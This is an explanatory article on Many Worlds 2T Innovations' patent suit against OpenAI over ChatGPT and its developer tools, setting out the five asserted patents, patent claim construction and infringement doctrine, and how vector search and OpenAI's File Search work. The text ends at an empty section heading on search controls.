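# The Many Worlds patent lawsuit against OpenAI

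## The lawsuit, the five patents and how a patent claim is read

On August 31, 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations LLC sued OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the operating company behind ChatGPT, for patent infringement in the Marshall Division of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. A US patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Many Worlds alleges that ChatGPT and some of OpenAI's tools for software developers infringe five patents, which concern searching for text, tailoring results to a user and generating sentences. Many Worlds has to prove infringement of each patent separately, and OpenAI can dispute that its products do what a patent covers or challenge the patent itself.

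*OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, published by the patent-law news site IPWatchdog on September 2, lists the products accused of infringing the oldest of the five patents. The list includes five ChatGPT features: Memory, which carries facts about a user from one chat to the next; Shopping Research, which compares goods; Deep Research, which reads many sources and writes a report; Projects, which keeps related chats and files together; and Search, which looks things up on the web. It also includes two products for developers, Vector Stores, which hold a developer's documents in a form that a computer can search by meaning, and File Search, which queries them. For the other four patents, IPWatchdog describes accused systems, such as a "retrieval stack" or a "generation stack", without linking them to named products.

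Many Worlds wants a jury trial. It asks for royalties on past and continuing use, a larger award for what it alleges was willful infringement, and an injunction, a court order to stop infringing. It argues that it can sue in this district because a data-center campus in Denton County counts as OpenAI's place of business.

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether OpenAI has answered the complaint, moved to dismiss it or asked to move the case to another court. IPWatchdog's report, two days after the filing, gave no case number or judge, and OpenAI did not yet have to respond. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff has 90 days to serve a complaint, which in this case meant until the end of November. The defendant then has 21 days to respond, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to waive formal service, and patent plaintiffs often consent to more time. OpenAI's first response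 could therefore have come in September, or it might not be due until the new year.

Patent lawyers expect more suits over AI. Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had just filed its third patent suit since May against a cloud company, this one against Microsoft and also in the Eastern District of Texas. Christian Hurt, a patent litigator in Dallas, compared the trend to the dot-com patent litigation that followed the internet boom. However, most of the evidence for such a wave comes from hardware, while Many Worlds' suit is about software. MIT's new suit is about a chip, and the figures Robert cited are for disputes over computer memory.

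### The five patents

Many Worlds presents its patents as a remedy for the faults of older recommendation systems. It alleges that those systems relied on collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what similar people have liked, and paid too little attention to the content itself. Such a system has no ratings to work from when a film is new and no history when a user has just signed up, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Many Worlds also complains that the older systems could not explain their recommendations. It says the inventors addressed these faults by analyzing content and behavior together, with stored items linked by degrees of relatedness. It traces the patents to applications filed as early as March 29, 2011.

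The accusations use several technical terms. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector store is a searchable collection of embeddings, each linked to its text. Retrieval-augmented generation means finding relevant texts and giving them to a language model to use in its answer. "Content object" is the patents' term for a stored item, such as a document, that a system can find or recommend. Sampling controls are settings that affect how a language model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more or less random.

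Lawyers refer to a patent by the last three digits of its number, so U.S. Patent 8,676,742 is "the '742 patent". The right-hand column summarizes IPWatchdog's report on the complaint, so it describes OpenAI's products as Many Worlds sees them.

| Patent | Title | Issued | What Many Worlds accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| '742 (8,676,742) | Contextual Scope-Based Discovery Systems | March 18, 2014 | Vector-store search that organizes content by relatedness, the controls on how much it returns, and inferences from a user's past behavior |
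| '433 (8,843,433) | Integrated Search and Adaptive Discovery System and Method | September 23, 2014 | Retrieval-augmented recommendations, with relevance scores that infer a user's interest in a topic from usage |
| '202 (10,699,202) | Inferential-based Communications Method and System | June 30, 2020 | Text generation on OpenAI's servers that selects words using topic values drawn from the user's behavior, together with rules of syntax |
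| '603 (12,299,603) | Vector-Based Search Method and System | May 13, 2025 | Embedding stored content and the user's query, comparing the two, and returning the closest matches |
| '388 (12,307,388) | Probabilistically Tunable Conversational Method and System | May 20, 2025 | Sampling controls that a user can set, in text whose theme comes from a retrieved content object |

IPWatchdog dated the '433 patent to September 23, 2024, which is ten years too late. *Naomi Felina Moneypenny*, a page on Patent Leaderboard, a website that compiles patents by inventor, gives the date as September 23, 2014. The patent's number fits 2014 because the same inventors' No. 8,818,931 was issued in August of that year, while a patent they received on September 17, 2024 is No. 12,093,983. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issues patents on Tuesdays, and September 23 was a Tuesday in 2014 but a Monday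 in 2024. IPWatchdog also ranked the '433 patent as the second oldest, ahead of a patent from 2020, which is possible only if it was issued in 2014. The other four dates IPWatchdog gave match the inventors' listings.

The '603 and '388 patents issued a week apart in May 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's public release. As a rule, nobody can infringe a patent before it issues, so the period in dispute for these two is short. A separate question, whether their claims can rely on the 2011 applications, determines how much earlier technology OpenAI can use against them.

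### The inventors and the missing link in the ownership

Steven Dennis Flinn and Naomi Felina Moneypenny are the inventors on all five patents and have patented together for a long time. Patent Leaderboard's *Steven Dennis Flinn* lists 87 patents for Flinn, and the site lists 82 for Moneypenny. It places Flinn in Sugar Land, outside Houston, and Moneypenny in Bellevue, Washington. The titles of their earlier patents concern recommendations, matching people with one another and finding experts in a social network, while many of the recent titles concern neural networks. The pace has also risen, and Patent Leaderboard lists 20 patents issued to Flinn in 2025 alone.

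Most of this work went to ManyWorlds, Inc., a Houston company whose name differs from the plaintiff's only by a space and a suffix. Patent Leaderboard credits it with 53 of Flinn's 87 patents. *Contextually integrated learning layer*, an April 2014 patent that is not part of the suit, shows the usual route. Flinn and Moneypenny applied for it in their own names, and it lists ManyWorlds as the assignee, the party to whom inventors transfer their rights. The company seems to have done more than hold patents. According to Trea's *ManyWorlds, Inc*, a page in a database of patents and trademarks, it registered the names SYNXI, in the trademark class that includes software, and DATA-TO-LEARNING-TO-ACTION, in a class for business services. The USPTO ordinarily requires proof that a name is used in trade before registering it, so ManyWorlds probably offered products or services under both names.

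How the five patents reached Many Worlds 2T Innovations LLC is not established. The similar name makes a link to ManyWorlds, Inc. likely but not certain. Patent Leaderboard lists five of Flinn's 20 patents from 2025 under ManyWorlds and eleven under an unknown owner. Twelve of the 20 share a single title, on "iterative attention" in neural networks, and three others concern video. The eleven patents without a known owner probably come from the twelve with the shared title, in which case the '603 and '388 patents most likely issued to ManyWorlds. The site does not match owners to individual patents, so it cannot confirm this, and it shows no transfer to the plaintiff.

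Other patents by the pair have gone to other companies. Patent Leaderboard lists five under Uber Technologies and eight of Flinn's under World Assets Consulting AG, and Trea lists World Assets as the owner of a 2015 patent on explaining recommendations. According to *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis that ChatGPT wrote from the complaints, another company, Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies LLC, sued OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 over five more of the pair's patents.

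A plaintiff generally needs to own the patent, or hold all the substantial rights in it, on the day it sues. The law requires a transfer to be in writing. Recording the transfer with the USPTO is voluntary, but new owners usually do it because a later buyer who didn't know about an unrecorded transfer can end up owning the patent. If Many Worlds had a gap in its chain of ownership, OpenAI could ask the judge to dismiss the case. Nothing reported so far points to one.

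It is also unclear whether Many Worlds sells any product or only licenses and enforces patents. IPWatchdog mentioned no product. The request for royalties fits a licensing company, since a competitor of OpenAI would normally claim lost sales as well, but many companies with products ask for royalties too.

### What a claim is, and why two out of three is not enough

Most of a patent consists of drawings and text that explain the invention to other people in the field. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end, and only they define what others may not make, use or sell without permission. A title such as "Vector-Based Search Method and System" does not give the patent's owner rights over all searching with vectors.

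Each claim is made up of elements, and every one of them is a requirement. Take an invented claim with three:

> A bicycle lamp comprising: a light; a sensor that measures how dark it is; and a switch that turns the light on at a level of darkness that the rider chooses.

Suppose a rival sells a lamp with a light, a darkness sensor and a switch that comes on at a level the factory has fixed. This lamp does not infringe, because it lacks a switch that works at a level the rider chooses. It doesn't matter that the sensor was the clever part, or that the two lamps look identical. Adding features does not avoid infringement, however. "Comprising" means "including at least", so a lamp with all three elements and a bell still infringes.

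A product can also meet an element by an equivalent, meaning something that differs only insubstantially from what the claim describes. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), a dispute about purifying dyes in which the claim required a pH from approximately 6.0 to 9.0 and the accused process ran at 5.0. But the Court told judges and juries to apply the rule to each element separately, so that it could never eliminate an element. An argument that the factory-set lamp infringes by equivalence would therefore probably fail, because treating a fixed level as equivalent to a chosen one would remove "that the rider chooses" from the claim.

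Under this rule, Many Worlds must show that OpenAI's products contain every element of at least one claim. One valid claim per patent is enough, and a patent often has twenty or more. IPWatchdog paraphrased the accusations and gave no claim numbers. Paraphrases tend to leave out a claim's less familiar, more specific elements, so they are a poor guide to what Many Worlds must prove. An accusation that OpenAI embeds a query, compares it with stored vectors and returns the best matches describes many search systems. If the claim also requires something unusual, the case will be about that requirement.

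A patent plaintiff must provide more detail as the case proceeds. To survive a motion to dismiss, it must give facts that make infringement plausible, but it does not have to address a claim element by element, as the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Bot M8 v. Sony* (2021). Later, the Eastern District's local patent rules require a chart that shows where the plaintiff finds each element of each asserted claim in each accused product. Many Worlds will need documents and source code from OpenAI to fill in parts of that chart, because much of what ChatGPT does happens on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders can't see it. At trial, Many Worlds must show that each element is more likely present than not.

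### How a court decides what the words mean

Before comparing a product with a patent claim, a court has to decide what the claim's words mean. Lawyers call this claim construction, and since *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996) it has been the judge's job, not the jury's. Herbert Markman had a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry-cleaning shop, and his claim required the system to maintain an "inventory". Westview's system tracked invoices but could not track individual garments. A jury found infringement. The trial judge read "inventory" to include the clothes themselves and therefore set the verdict aside, and the Supreme Court agreed that interpreting the claim was up to the judge.

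The Federal Circuit set out the method in *Phillips v. AWH* (2005). A judge starts with the ordinary meaning a term would have had for a person skilled in the field at the time of the invention. The best evidence of that meaning is the patent's other claims, its description, and the record of what the inventors told the examiner to get the patent granted. Dictionaries and expert witnesses carry less weight. If the patents go back to 2011, as Many Worlds alleges, a word in them could be read as engineers understood it then, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

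Suppose a third bicycle lamp has a button for "town" and a button for "country", each of which turns the light on at its own preset level. The question is whether a rider who presses "town" chooses a level of darkness. If the patent's description includes a lamp with preset buttons, the judge will probably say yes. If the inventor got the patent by telling the examiner that an older lamp was different because it had presets, the inventor cannot now claim that the patent covers presets.

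Several phrases in IPWatchdog's account could lead to similar disputes over meaning. Many Worlds says that OpenAI's relevance thresholds and result limits set the scope of a "contextual neighborhood", and that ChatGPT's text generation enforces "syntactical rules". Neither phrase is standard in language model documentation. A judge might read them broadly enough to cover what OpenAI does, or limit them to the particular structures in the patents' descriptions.

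A broad reading of a claim can also hurt the plaintiff. A court must give the claim the same meaning when deciding whether a product infringes it and whether it was new. A reading that covers ChatGPT may also cover older search engines, and a claim that covers what people already had is invalid. Many Worlds therefore needs a reading broad enough to include ChatGPT but narrow enough to exclude earlier technology.

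### Direct and induced infringement

Many Worlds alleges both direct and induced infringement of each of the five patents. Direct infringement means making, using, selling or offering to sell the patented invention in the United States without permission. The infringer's state of mind is irrelevant, so a company that has never heard of a patent and developed the same invention independently still infringes.

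Direct infringement is simple to argue where OpenAI's own servers do everything a claim requires, but harder where the work is split. A developer who uses File Search chooses and uploads the documents and writes the software that sends the queries, while OpenAI creates the embeddings and runs the search. This split is a particular problem for claims to a method, as opposed to a system, because someone must be responsible for every step. In *Akamai v. Limelight* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that a party can be responsible for steps another party performs if it directs or controls that performance, or if the two form a joint enterprise. The court found direction or control where a company made certain steps a condition of using its service and set their manner and timing. With a claim to a system, the user may be the infringer. The same court held in *Centillion Data Systems v. Qwest* (2011)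 that a customer "uses" a system by putting the whole of it to work and getting the benefit, even if most of the computers belong to the company that provides it.

A party induces infringement when it gets someone else to infringe. A shop might sell a lamp with no sensor, along with a leaflet telling riders to clip one on. A rider who follows the leaflet completes the patented lamp and infringes directly, and the shop has induced that infringement without making the whole lamp itself. Many Worlds could similarly argue that OpenAI's instructions lead developers to build applications that meet every element of a claim. It would first have to show that a developer or user directly infringes, because the Supreme Court held in *Limelight v. Akamai* (2014) that there is no inducement without direct infringement.

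The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about a copied deep fryer, that an inducer must also know that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. It is not enough that it should have known. The Court counted willful blindness as knowledge. A company is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The fryer's maker had asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied the design. A sincere belief that the product does not infringe is a defense to inducement, but the Court held in *Commil v. Cisco* (2015) that a sincere belief that the patent is invalid is not.

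So the date OpenAI learned of these patents matters for both inducement and the allegation of willfulness. IPWatchdog reported no warning letter or license offer before the suit. If OpenAI received neither and did not otherwise know of the patents, its knowledge began with the complaint, and only what it did afterwards could count as inducement. Trial judges disagree on whether knowledge gained from a complaint can count in the suit that the complaint starts.

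Many of the best-known suits against AI companies concern copyright rather than patents. Copyright protects expression, such as the wording of an article, and a defendant infringes only by copying. Esfandiari (2026), in *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT’s Use of Its How-To Library*, reported one such case six days before Many Worlds sued. In New York, OpenAI is defending the training of language models on copyrighted works as fair use, an exception for certain unlicensed uses, and in late October it published excerpts from 20 filings that support its position, as Esfandiari (2026) described in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training*. Patent law has no general fair use exception. The accusations in Marshall, as reported, also do not concern where OpenAI got its training data. Even if OpenAI licensed every book and article it has ever used, File Search would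 still compare a query with stored vectors in the way that Many Worlds says infringes.

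## Vector search and the '603 patent

Many Worlds bases its '603 accusation on OpenAI's use of vector search, which finds text by comparing embeddings. The technique is common outside OpenAI, and several database companies sell it. Whether the accusation fits depends on details of OpenAI's software, and OpenAI publishes only some of them.

### How vector search works

A keyword search for "flat tire" can miss a page headed "repairing a puncture", because the two have no word in common. Vector search can match them because it compares embeddings instead of words. The embeddings come from a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text which words people use in similar ways. According to the University of Basel's *Multimedia Retrieval* (2025), a set of lecture slides, the breakthrough was Word2vec in 2013, which showed that arithmetic on lists of numbers could capture relations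 of meaning. BERT, in 2018, took account of the surrounding text, so that "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". An embedding can be hundreds or even thousands of numbers long, as the software company Oracle explains in Oracle's *What Is Vector Search?*

The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki divides the process into embedding, indexing, querying and matching. Most systems first split long documents into chunks and embed each chunk separately, because a single embedding for a whole bicycle manual would blend brakes, gears and lights together. They store every embedding with its text in an index, which arranges the embeddings for fast search. When a query arrives, the system embeds it with the same model, scores the stored embeddings by how close they are to the query's embedding, and returns the texts with the best scores.

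The query and the documents must be embedded with the same model because each model maps text to vectors differently. Comparing embeddings from two models is like looking up one map's grid reference on a map with a different grid.

A common way to score closeness is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings when each is drawn as an arrow from zero. It ranges from -1 to 1, and a higher score means that two items are more alike, as the computer company IBM explains in IBM's *What is content-based filtering?* For a query q and a document d, each with two numbers, the formula is:

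cosine similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂) / (√(q₁² + q₂²) × √(d₁² + d₂²))

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions count. Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8) and there are three documents. All four arrows have length 1, so the division changes nothing here.

| Document | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
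|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |

A search for the two best results returns A and B. A document at (8, 6) would tie with A, because it points in the same direction and the formula cancels its greater length.

Engineers can also measure the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows. The distances from the query are about 0.28 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.89 for C, which puts the documents in the same order. When every arrow has a length of 1, the square of the distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures always give the same ranking. Users would see the same results with either measure, but the choice could matter in court because Many Worlds specifically accuses OpenAI of using cosine similarity.

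### How OpenAI's File Search works

A language model learns from its training text, which doesn't include a company's private files or anything that has happened since the training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies the missing information. When a bicycle shop's customer asks how to change the brake pads, the software searches the shop's manuals and gives the model the question along with the most relevant passages, which the model uses to write an answer. File Search does this for developers who don't want to build the search themselves.

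By default, File Search splits files into chunks of 800 tokens, roughly 600 English words, and each chunk overlaps the next by 400 tokens, according to OpenAI's guide to the tool. A new chunk therefore starts every 400 tokens, and a manual of 2,000 tokens becomes four chunks. The overlap protects passages that would otherwise be cut in two at a boundary. Developers can change both numbers but cannot raise the overlap above the default proportion of half the chunk size, according to OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a reference page on setting up a store.

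File Search embeds the chunks with a model called text-embedding-3-large, at 256 dimensions, or 256 numbers per chunk. The model can produce up to 3,072. Shorter embeddings take less space and are faster to compare, but they are somewhat less accurate.

File Search rewrites each question to suit the search and can split a complicated one into several searches that run at once. It searches by keyword as well as by meaning, then reranks the results. By default it adds at most 20 chunks to the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. At 800 tokens each, that is up to 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 words. The model receives the text of the chunks, not their embeddings.

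This guide covers File Search in OpenAI's Assistants interface, which OpenAI had told developers it would shut down on August 26, 2026, five days before Many Worlds sued. The older interface still matters because the '603 patent issued in May 2025, and any infringement since then counts. The newer interface probably splits files in the same way. OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, the reference for managing stores through its programming interface, lists the current default as chunks of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. It also describes a separate request for searching a vector store, which lets a developer find chunks without having a language model write anything.

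### The accusation beside the documentation

The left-hand column of the table below lists the parts of the '603 accusation, as IPWatchdog reported them. ("Vector" here means "embedding".) IPWatchdog did not reproduce the patent's independent claims, the ones that don't build on another claim, so OpenAI's documentation can show whether the accusation is plausible, but not whether OpenAI infringes.

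| Accusation, as reported | What OpenAI documents about File Search | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Embeds stored content objects in a vector space | Splits files into chunks and embeds them at 256 dimensions | Documented, if a chunk counts as a content object |
| Uses neural network models to do so | Names the model, text-embedding-3-large | Inferred, since modern text-embedding models are neural networks |
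| Embeds the user's query in the same space | Rewrites the query and runs a search by meaning | Inferred, since the scores would otherwise mean nothing |
| Compares the vectors by cosine similarity | Lists no similarity measure among the default settings | Unknown |
| Selects the highest-scoring vectors | Reranks the results and picks the most relevant | Inferred, since the tool needs a first selection to rerank |
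| Returns the corresponding content | Adds up to 20 chunks to the model's context | Documented, if giving text to the model counts as returning it |

The claims fit File Search closely, as they would many other companies' search tools. The patent's timing may help explain the fit. The USPTO published the application on October 31, 2024, according to Trea, and File Search had been available since that spring. Flinn and Moneypenny could therefore have written or amended their claims with such products in mind. The Federal Circuit held in *Kingsdown v. Hollister* (1988) that this is not improper, though the claims still need support in the original description. Trea also lists ManyWorlds, Inc. as the owner of both the '603 and the '388 patents, which supports the view that they issued to the older company.

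OpenAI could dispute several of the matches in the table. It might argue that a content object is a whole document, whereas File Search embeds only pieces of documents. The answer probably depends on whether the patent's description treats a passage as a content object. Even if OpenAI won the point, a file of fewer than 800 tokens fits in a single chunk, so its embedding would still represent the whole document. That could be enough for Many Worlds to show infringement, because the Federal Circuit held in *Bell Communications Research v. Vitalink* (1995) that a product that only sometimes carries out a patented method still infringes. The damages might then cover only part of the product's use.

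OpenAI has another argument because File Search rewrites queries before embedding them. If a customer types "my brakes squeal, what now?" and File Search embeds "causes of bicycle brake noise", it hasn't embedded the customer's own words. A patent claim that describes embedding "a query" would probably cover the rewritten version, but one that specifies the query "received from the user" would be easier to dispute. Many Worlds could reply that the rewritten query is still the user's query, just reworded.

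The largest gap in the public evidence is whether OpenAI uses cosine similarity. It is the most likely measure, because OpenAI recommends it to developers who compare its embeddings themselves. OpenAI's embeddings have a length of 1, so a program can skip the division and get the same score by only multiplying and adding, as in the worked example. A judge would probably regard that shortcut as cosine similarity.

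If File Search instead measures straight-line distance, Many Worlds would have to argue that distance is equivalent to cosine similarity. The argument would be mathematically strong, since both measures produce the same ranking when every vector has a length of 1, but it could fail because of the patent's history. In *Festo v. SMC* (2002), the Supreme Court held that inventors who narrow a claim to get a patent granted are presumed to have given up everything between the old wording and the new. If an earlier draft of the claim covered any measure of similarity, and Flinn and Moneypenny changed it to cosine similarity to satisfy the examiner, Many Worlds would probably be unable to claim the other measures as equivalents. The USPTO's file on the application would show whether they made that change.

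Whether a system "returns" content may depend on who receives it. File Search gives chunks to the language model, which writes the answer the customer sees. If the claim requires the system to deliver the stored content to a user, that answer might not qualify, especially when it paraphrases. A direct search of a vector store sends the chunks back to the developer's software, so it fits such a claim better. Many Worlds might therefore have a stronger case against Vector Stores than against the File Search tool built on them.

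### Three harder cases

#### Keyword search

Many keyword search engines rank results with a formula called BM25. The search company Elastic explains in *What is vector search?* that BM25 gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a document and the rarer it is in the whole collection. BM25 doesn't use a neural network, so a search that uses only BM25 falls outside the accusation as reported. File Search isn't excluded on this ground, because it also searches by meaning. This distinction matters more for products such as ChatGPT Search, if any of them find pages by keyword alone.

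This case would depend on the words "neural network", because "vector" alone might not exclude keyword search. IBM describes an older method, the "bag of words", in which each word in the collection has its own position in the list of numbers. With positions for "red", "lamp" and "bell", the phrase "red lamp" becomes (1, 1, 0) and "red bell" becomes (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5 because they share one of their two words, regardless of what the words mean.

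If the claim requires only vectors and cosine similarity, it would cover a search engine that works like this. An engineer in 2011 would have considered such word counts ordinary vectors. That reading would also let many older search technologies be used to challenge the patent's validity. BM25 itself would probably still fall outside the claim, because its score can be written as the dot product of two vectors but is not divided by their lengths, as cosine similarity requires.

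#### An index that skips most of the vectors

In their IBM explainer *What is vector search?*, Syed and Russi name k-nearest neighbor search as a typical method, which finds the k stored vectors closest to the query, where k is a chosen number. The simplest version scores every stored vector, which is slow in a large collection. With a million vectors of 256 numbers each, a single query would take 256 million multiplications.

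Large systems therefore use approximate methods, which find good matches without scanning the whole collection. The database company Cockroach Labs describes a widely used one, Hierarchical Navigable Small World, which arranges the vectors in layers. A search starts in a sparse upper layer, moves from vector to vector toward the query, then continues in a fuller layer below, much as a driver takes the highway to the right town before using local streets. The search occasionally misses the best match.

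OpenAI's default settings for File Search do not show which kind of index it uses. If it uses an approximate one, the case could depend on the exact wording of the patent claim. A claim to comparing the query with "each" stored vector would not literally cover a search that skips most of them, but a claim to comparing it with "a plurality of" stored vectors would, since in patents that phrase means two or more. IPWatchdog's paraphrase uses "the stored vectors", which could support either reading.

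The doctrine of equivalents would be unlikely to help a patent holder whose claim says "each". In *Moore U.S.A. v. Standard Register* (2000), a patent on a mailing form required strips of adhesive along a majority of the form's length, and the strips on the accused form covered about 48%. The Federal Circuit refused to treat a minority as equivalent to a majority, even when the two were that close. A search that scores a small fraction of the vectors is much further from scoring each of them than 48% is from a majority.

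The meaning of "highest-scoring" could also be disputed. Suppose an approximate search of the three documents above never reaches A and returns B, with a score of 0.8, as its best match. B has the highest score of the vectors that the search compared, but not of all those in the store. Many Worlds would want the first meaning. It could also look for customers with small collections, because many systems score every vector in a small collection. Under *Bell*, those searches might infringe even if searches of larger collections did not.

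#### Embeddings from somewhere else

If a customer supplied ready-made embeddings, OpenAI would not perform that step of the accused process. File Search does not seem to allow this. Developers add files to a vector store, and OpenAI creates the embeddings. Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit that imitates OpenAI's interface, lets developers choose their own embedding model and presents this as an option the standard OpenAI interface does not offer.

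The split arises more often in other arrangements. A developer might get embeddings for both documents and queries from OpenAI but store and compare them in another company's database. OpenAI would then do the embedding, and someone else would do the comparing, selecting and returning. A developer might also run the entire search elsewhere and send only the resulting text to an OpenAI model. OpenAI would then perform none of the steps that Many Worlds reportedly accuses under this patent, which end before any model writes an answer.

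The verbs in the claim would decide these cases. If the claim requires "generating" vectors from the content, Many Worlds would need to show that one party was responsible for every step or, for a system claim, that one party put the whole system to use. If the claim begins with vectors already in storage, it doesn't matter who made them. The database's owner would then be the more obvious target, and Many Worlds could hold OpenAI liable only by showing that the company had induced the infringement, for example with instructions that told developers how to connect its embeddings to such a database.

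## Personalized retrieval and the '742 and '433 patents

The '603 accusation, as reported, would apply to a search that treats every user alike. The accusations on the two oldest patents, '742 and '433, also depend on what OpenAI's products infer about the person searching. That makes them harder to prove from public evidence, because OpenAI publishes less about how ChatGPT uses a person's history than about how File Search ranks text.

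### Collaborative filtering and the cold-start problem

An older patent, *Method and apparatus for item recommendation using automated collaborative filtering*, describes how collaborative filtering usually works. The system stores each user's ratings and calculates how closely users agree with one another. To recommend items to someone, it finds the users with the most similar tastes and uses their ratings to predict that person's.

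Suppose a bicycle shop's customers rate its goods from 1 to 5:

| Customer | Lamp | Lock | Pump | New helmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Dev (joined today) | – | – | – | – |

Ana and Ben agree about the lamp and the lock, so the system predicts that Ana will like the pump as much as Ben did. Chloe's low rating has little effect on the prediction because she and Ana disagree about everything else. The helmet arrived today and nobody has rated it, so the system has no basis for recommending it to anyone. The system also can't find customers similar to Dev. These are the two forms of the cold-start problem.

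Real tables are mostly blank even after years of use. An MIT roadmap of recommendation systems describes MovieLens 1M, a standard dataset of about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Those users could have given more than 22 million ratings, so about 95% of the table is empty.

Content-based recommendation compares the items themselves. If the new helmet has a built-in light, a content-based system can recommend it on the first day to Ana, who liked the lamp. It still can't help Dev until Dev shows an interest in something.

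Many Worlds presents its patents as a solution to these problems, but the inventors started from different ones. The USPTO published the application behind the '742 patent, *Contextual Scope-Based Discovery Systems*, a year after its filing in October 2011. In it, Flinn and Moneypenny (2012) complained that business software kept information in rigid hierarchies that adapted poorly, and that personalized recommendations confined people to a narrow range of interests. Their system even uses collaborative filtering, in several steps that look for items the most similar users have saved, rated highly or opened often. It can also compare the contents of items, which would help with a new helmet, but the application doesn't present the cold-start problem as the reason for the invention.

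### Fuzzy networks and contextual neighborhoods

A fuzzy network, as Flinn and Moneypenny define it, consists of nodes whose relationships vary in degree, whereas a file in an ordinary folder system is either in a folder or not. The degree is typically a number from 0, for no relationship, to 1. It can differ by direction, so a topic might relate to a document by 0.3 while the document relates to the topic by 0.5. Some nodes are content objects, such as documents, and others are topic objects, which are labels like "brakes" with no document of their own.

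The application gives sample rules for turning an existing filing system into a fuzzy network. Suppose a shop has two collections, "Brakes" and "Repairs", with four files each, and two of the files are in both. The overlap is two of six different files, or 33%. An overlap of more than 25% produces a link of 0.6 between the two topics, and one of more than 50% produces a link of 0.8. Each file gets a link of 0.95 to the topic of its collection. The system can then adjust the links as people use the files, for example by strengthening the link between files they tend to open at about the same time.

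A contextual neighborhood is the part of the network around whatever the user is looking at, and its scope is how far it extends. In one example, the user chooses a setting V from 1, the broadest, to 5, the narrowest. The neighborhood then includes every item whose relationship R to the current topic satisfies:

R > V − 1

If relationships are measured on a scale that runs up to 5, and three manuals relate to "brakes" by 4.6, 3.2 and 0.9, a setting of 1 includes all three, a setting of 3 includes the first two, and a setting of 5 includes only the first. *Contextually integrated learning layer*, another Flinn and Moneypenny patent filed the same day, also describes a neighborhood whose scope the user sets.

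The first claim in the 2012 publication requires a function that establishes a contextual neighborhood within a fuzzy network, and a recommendation based on both that neighborhood and "an inference from a plurality of usage behaviors". A narrower independent claim adds an affinity vector, a list of values that represent how strongly the user is drawn to each object in the neighborhood.

Applicants often narrow their claims before the USPTO grants a patent. The granted claims of a related patent, *Contextually transformed learning layer*, include details such as an "activity stream" and a user's explicit choice from a selection interface. If the '742 claims gained similar details, Many Worlds has more to prove than it would under the 2012 wording.

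### Whether a vector store is a fuzzy network

According to IPWatchdog, Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI's vector stores organize content by degrees of relatedness and so correspond to the claimed network. The three documents from the File Search example show why this is plausible. Their embeddings were (0.8, 0.6) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 0) for C. The cosine similarity is 0.8 between A and C, 0.6 between A and B, and 0 between B and C. A diagram with a dot for each document and the similarity written on each connecting line looks like a fuzzy network.

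However, a search of the store doesn't need any of those three numbers. It compares each document with the query, which gave scores of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. OpenAI can argue that the patent requires relationships among the stored items, and that a vector store holds only their positions, even though the distances between them can be calculated.

Parts of the application support a broader reading, which would help Many Worlds. Flinn and Moneypenny wrote that vectors or matrices can represent a fuzzy network, and that a system can calculate distances between objects in a space with many dimensions. But each number in the vectors they described is an affinity, or weighted link, to a topic. A manual's vector might contain 0.8 for "brakes" and 0.3 for "wheels". The numbers in an OpenAI embedding are not labeled with topics in this way.

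The application's use of cosine similarity also favors OpenAI. It suggests comparing two folders by cosine similarity or correlation, a related measure, and using the result to set the relationship between them. In the sample rules, a correlation above 0.75 produces a relationship of at least 0.2, and one above 0.95 produces a relationship of 1. The similarity is evidence for the relationship, which the system records separately.

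OpenAI might also point out that the application lists "flat files" among the structures that are not fuzzy networks, but "flat" usually has a different meaning for a vector store. A flat file is a plain set of records, while a flat vector store usually means one whose index compares the query with every vector. The application also allows a system to keep its objects in flat files, so the storage format alone can't settle whether the system uses a fuzzy network.

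The type of index could matter more. Hierarchical Navigable Small World, the layered index that Cockroach Labs described, stores links between nearby vectors so that a search can move from one to the next. If OpenAI uses such an index, Many Worlds can point to an actual network. But those links ordinarily either exist or don't, which is how the application defines a network that is not fuzzy. Many Worlds would need to show that the degree of relatedness is part of the structure, perhaps because the software uses distances to decide which links to keep.

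Other uses of the vocabulary suggest that weighted links between items are essential. An earlier ManyWorlds patent, *Adaptive fuzzy network system and method*, claims a network in which each direction of each relationship has its own indicator. Outside the company, *MyLibrary@LANL*, by Rocha, Simas and colleagues, describes a research library recommender built from weighted graphs, some of them called fuzzy graphs, with weights based on how often items occurred together. OpenAI seems to have the better argument on this element, unless its software stores more relationships than its documentation describes.

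### Search controls as the scope of a neighborhood

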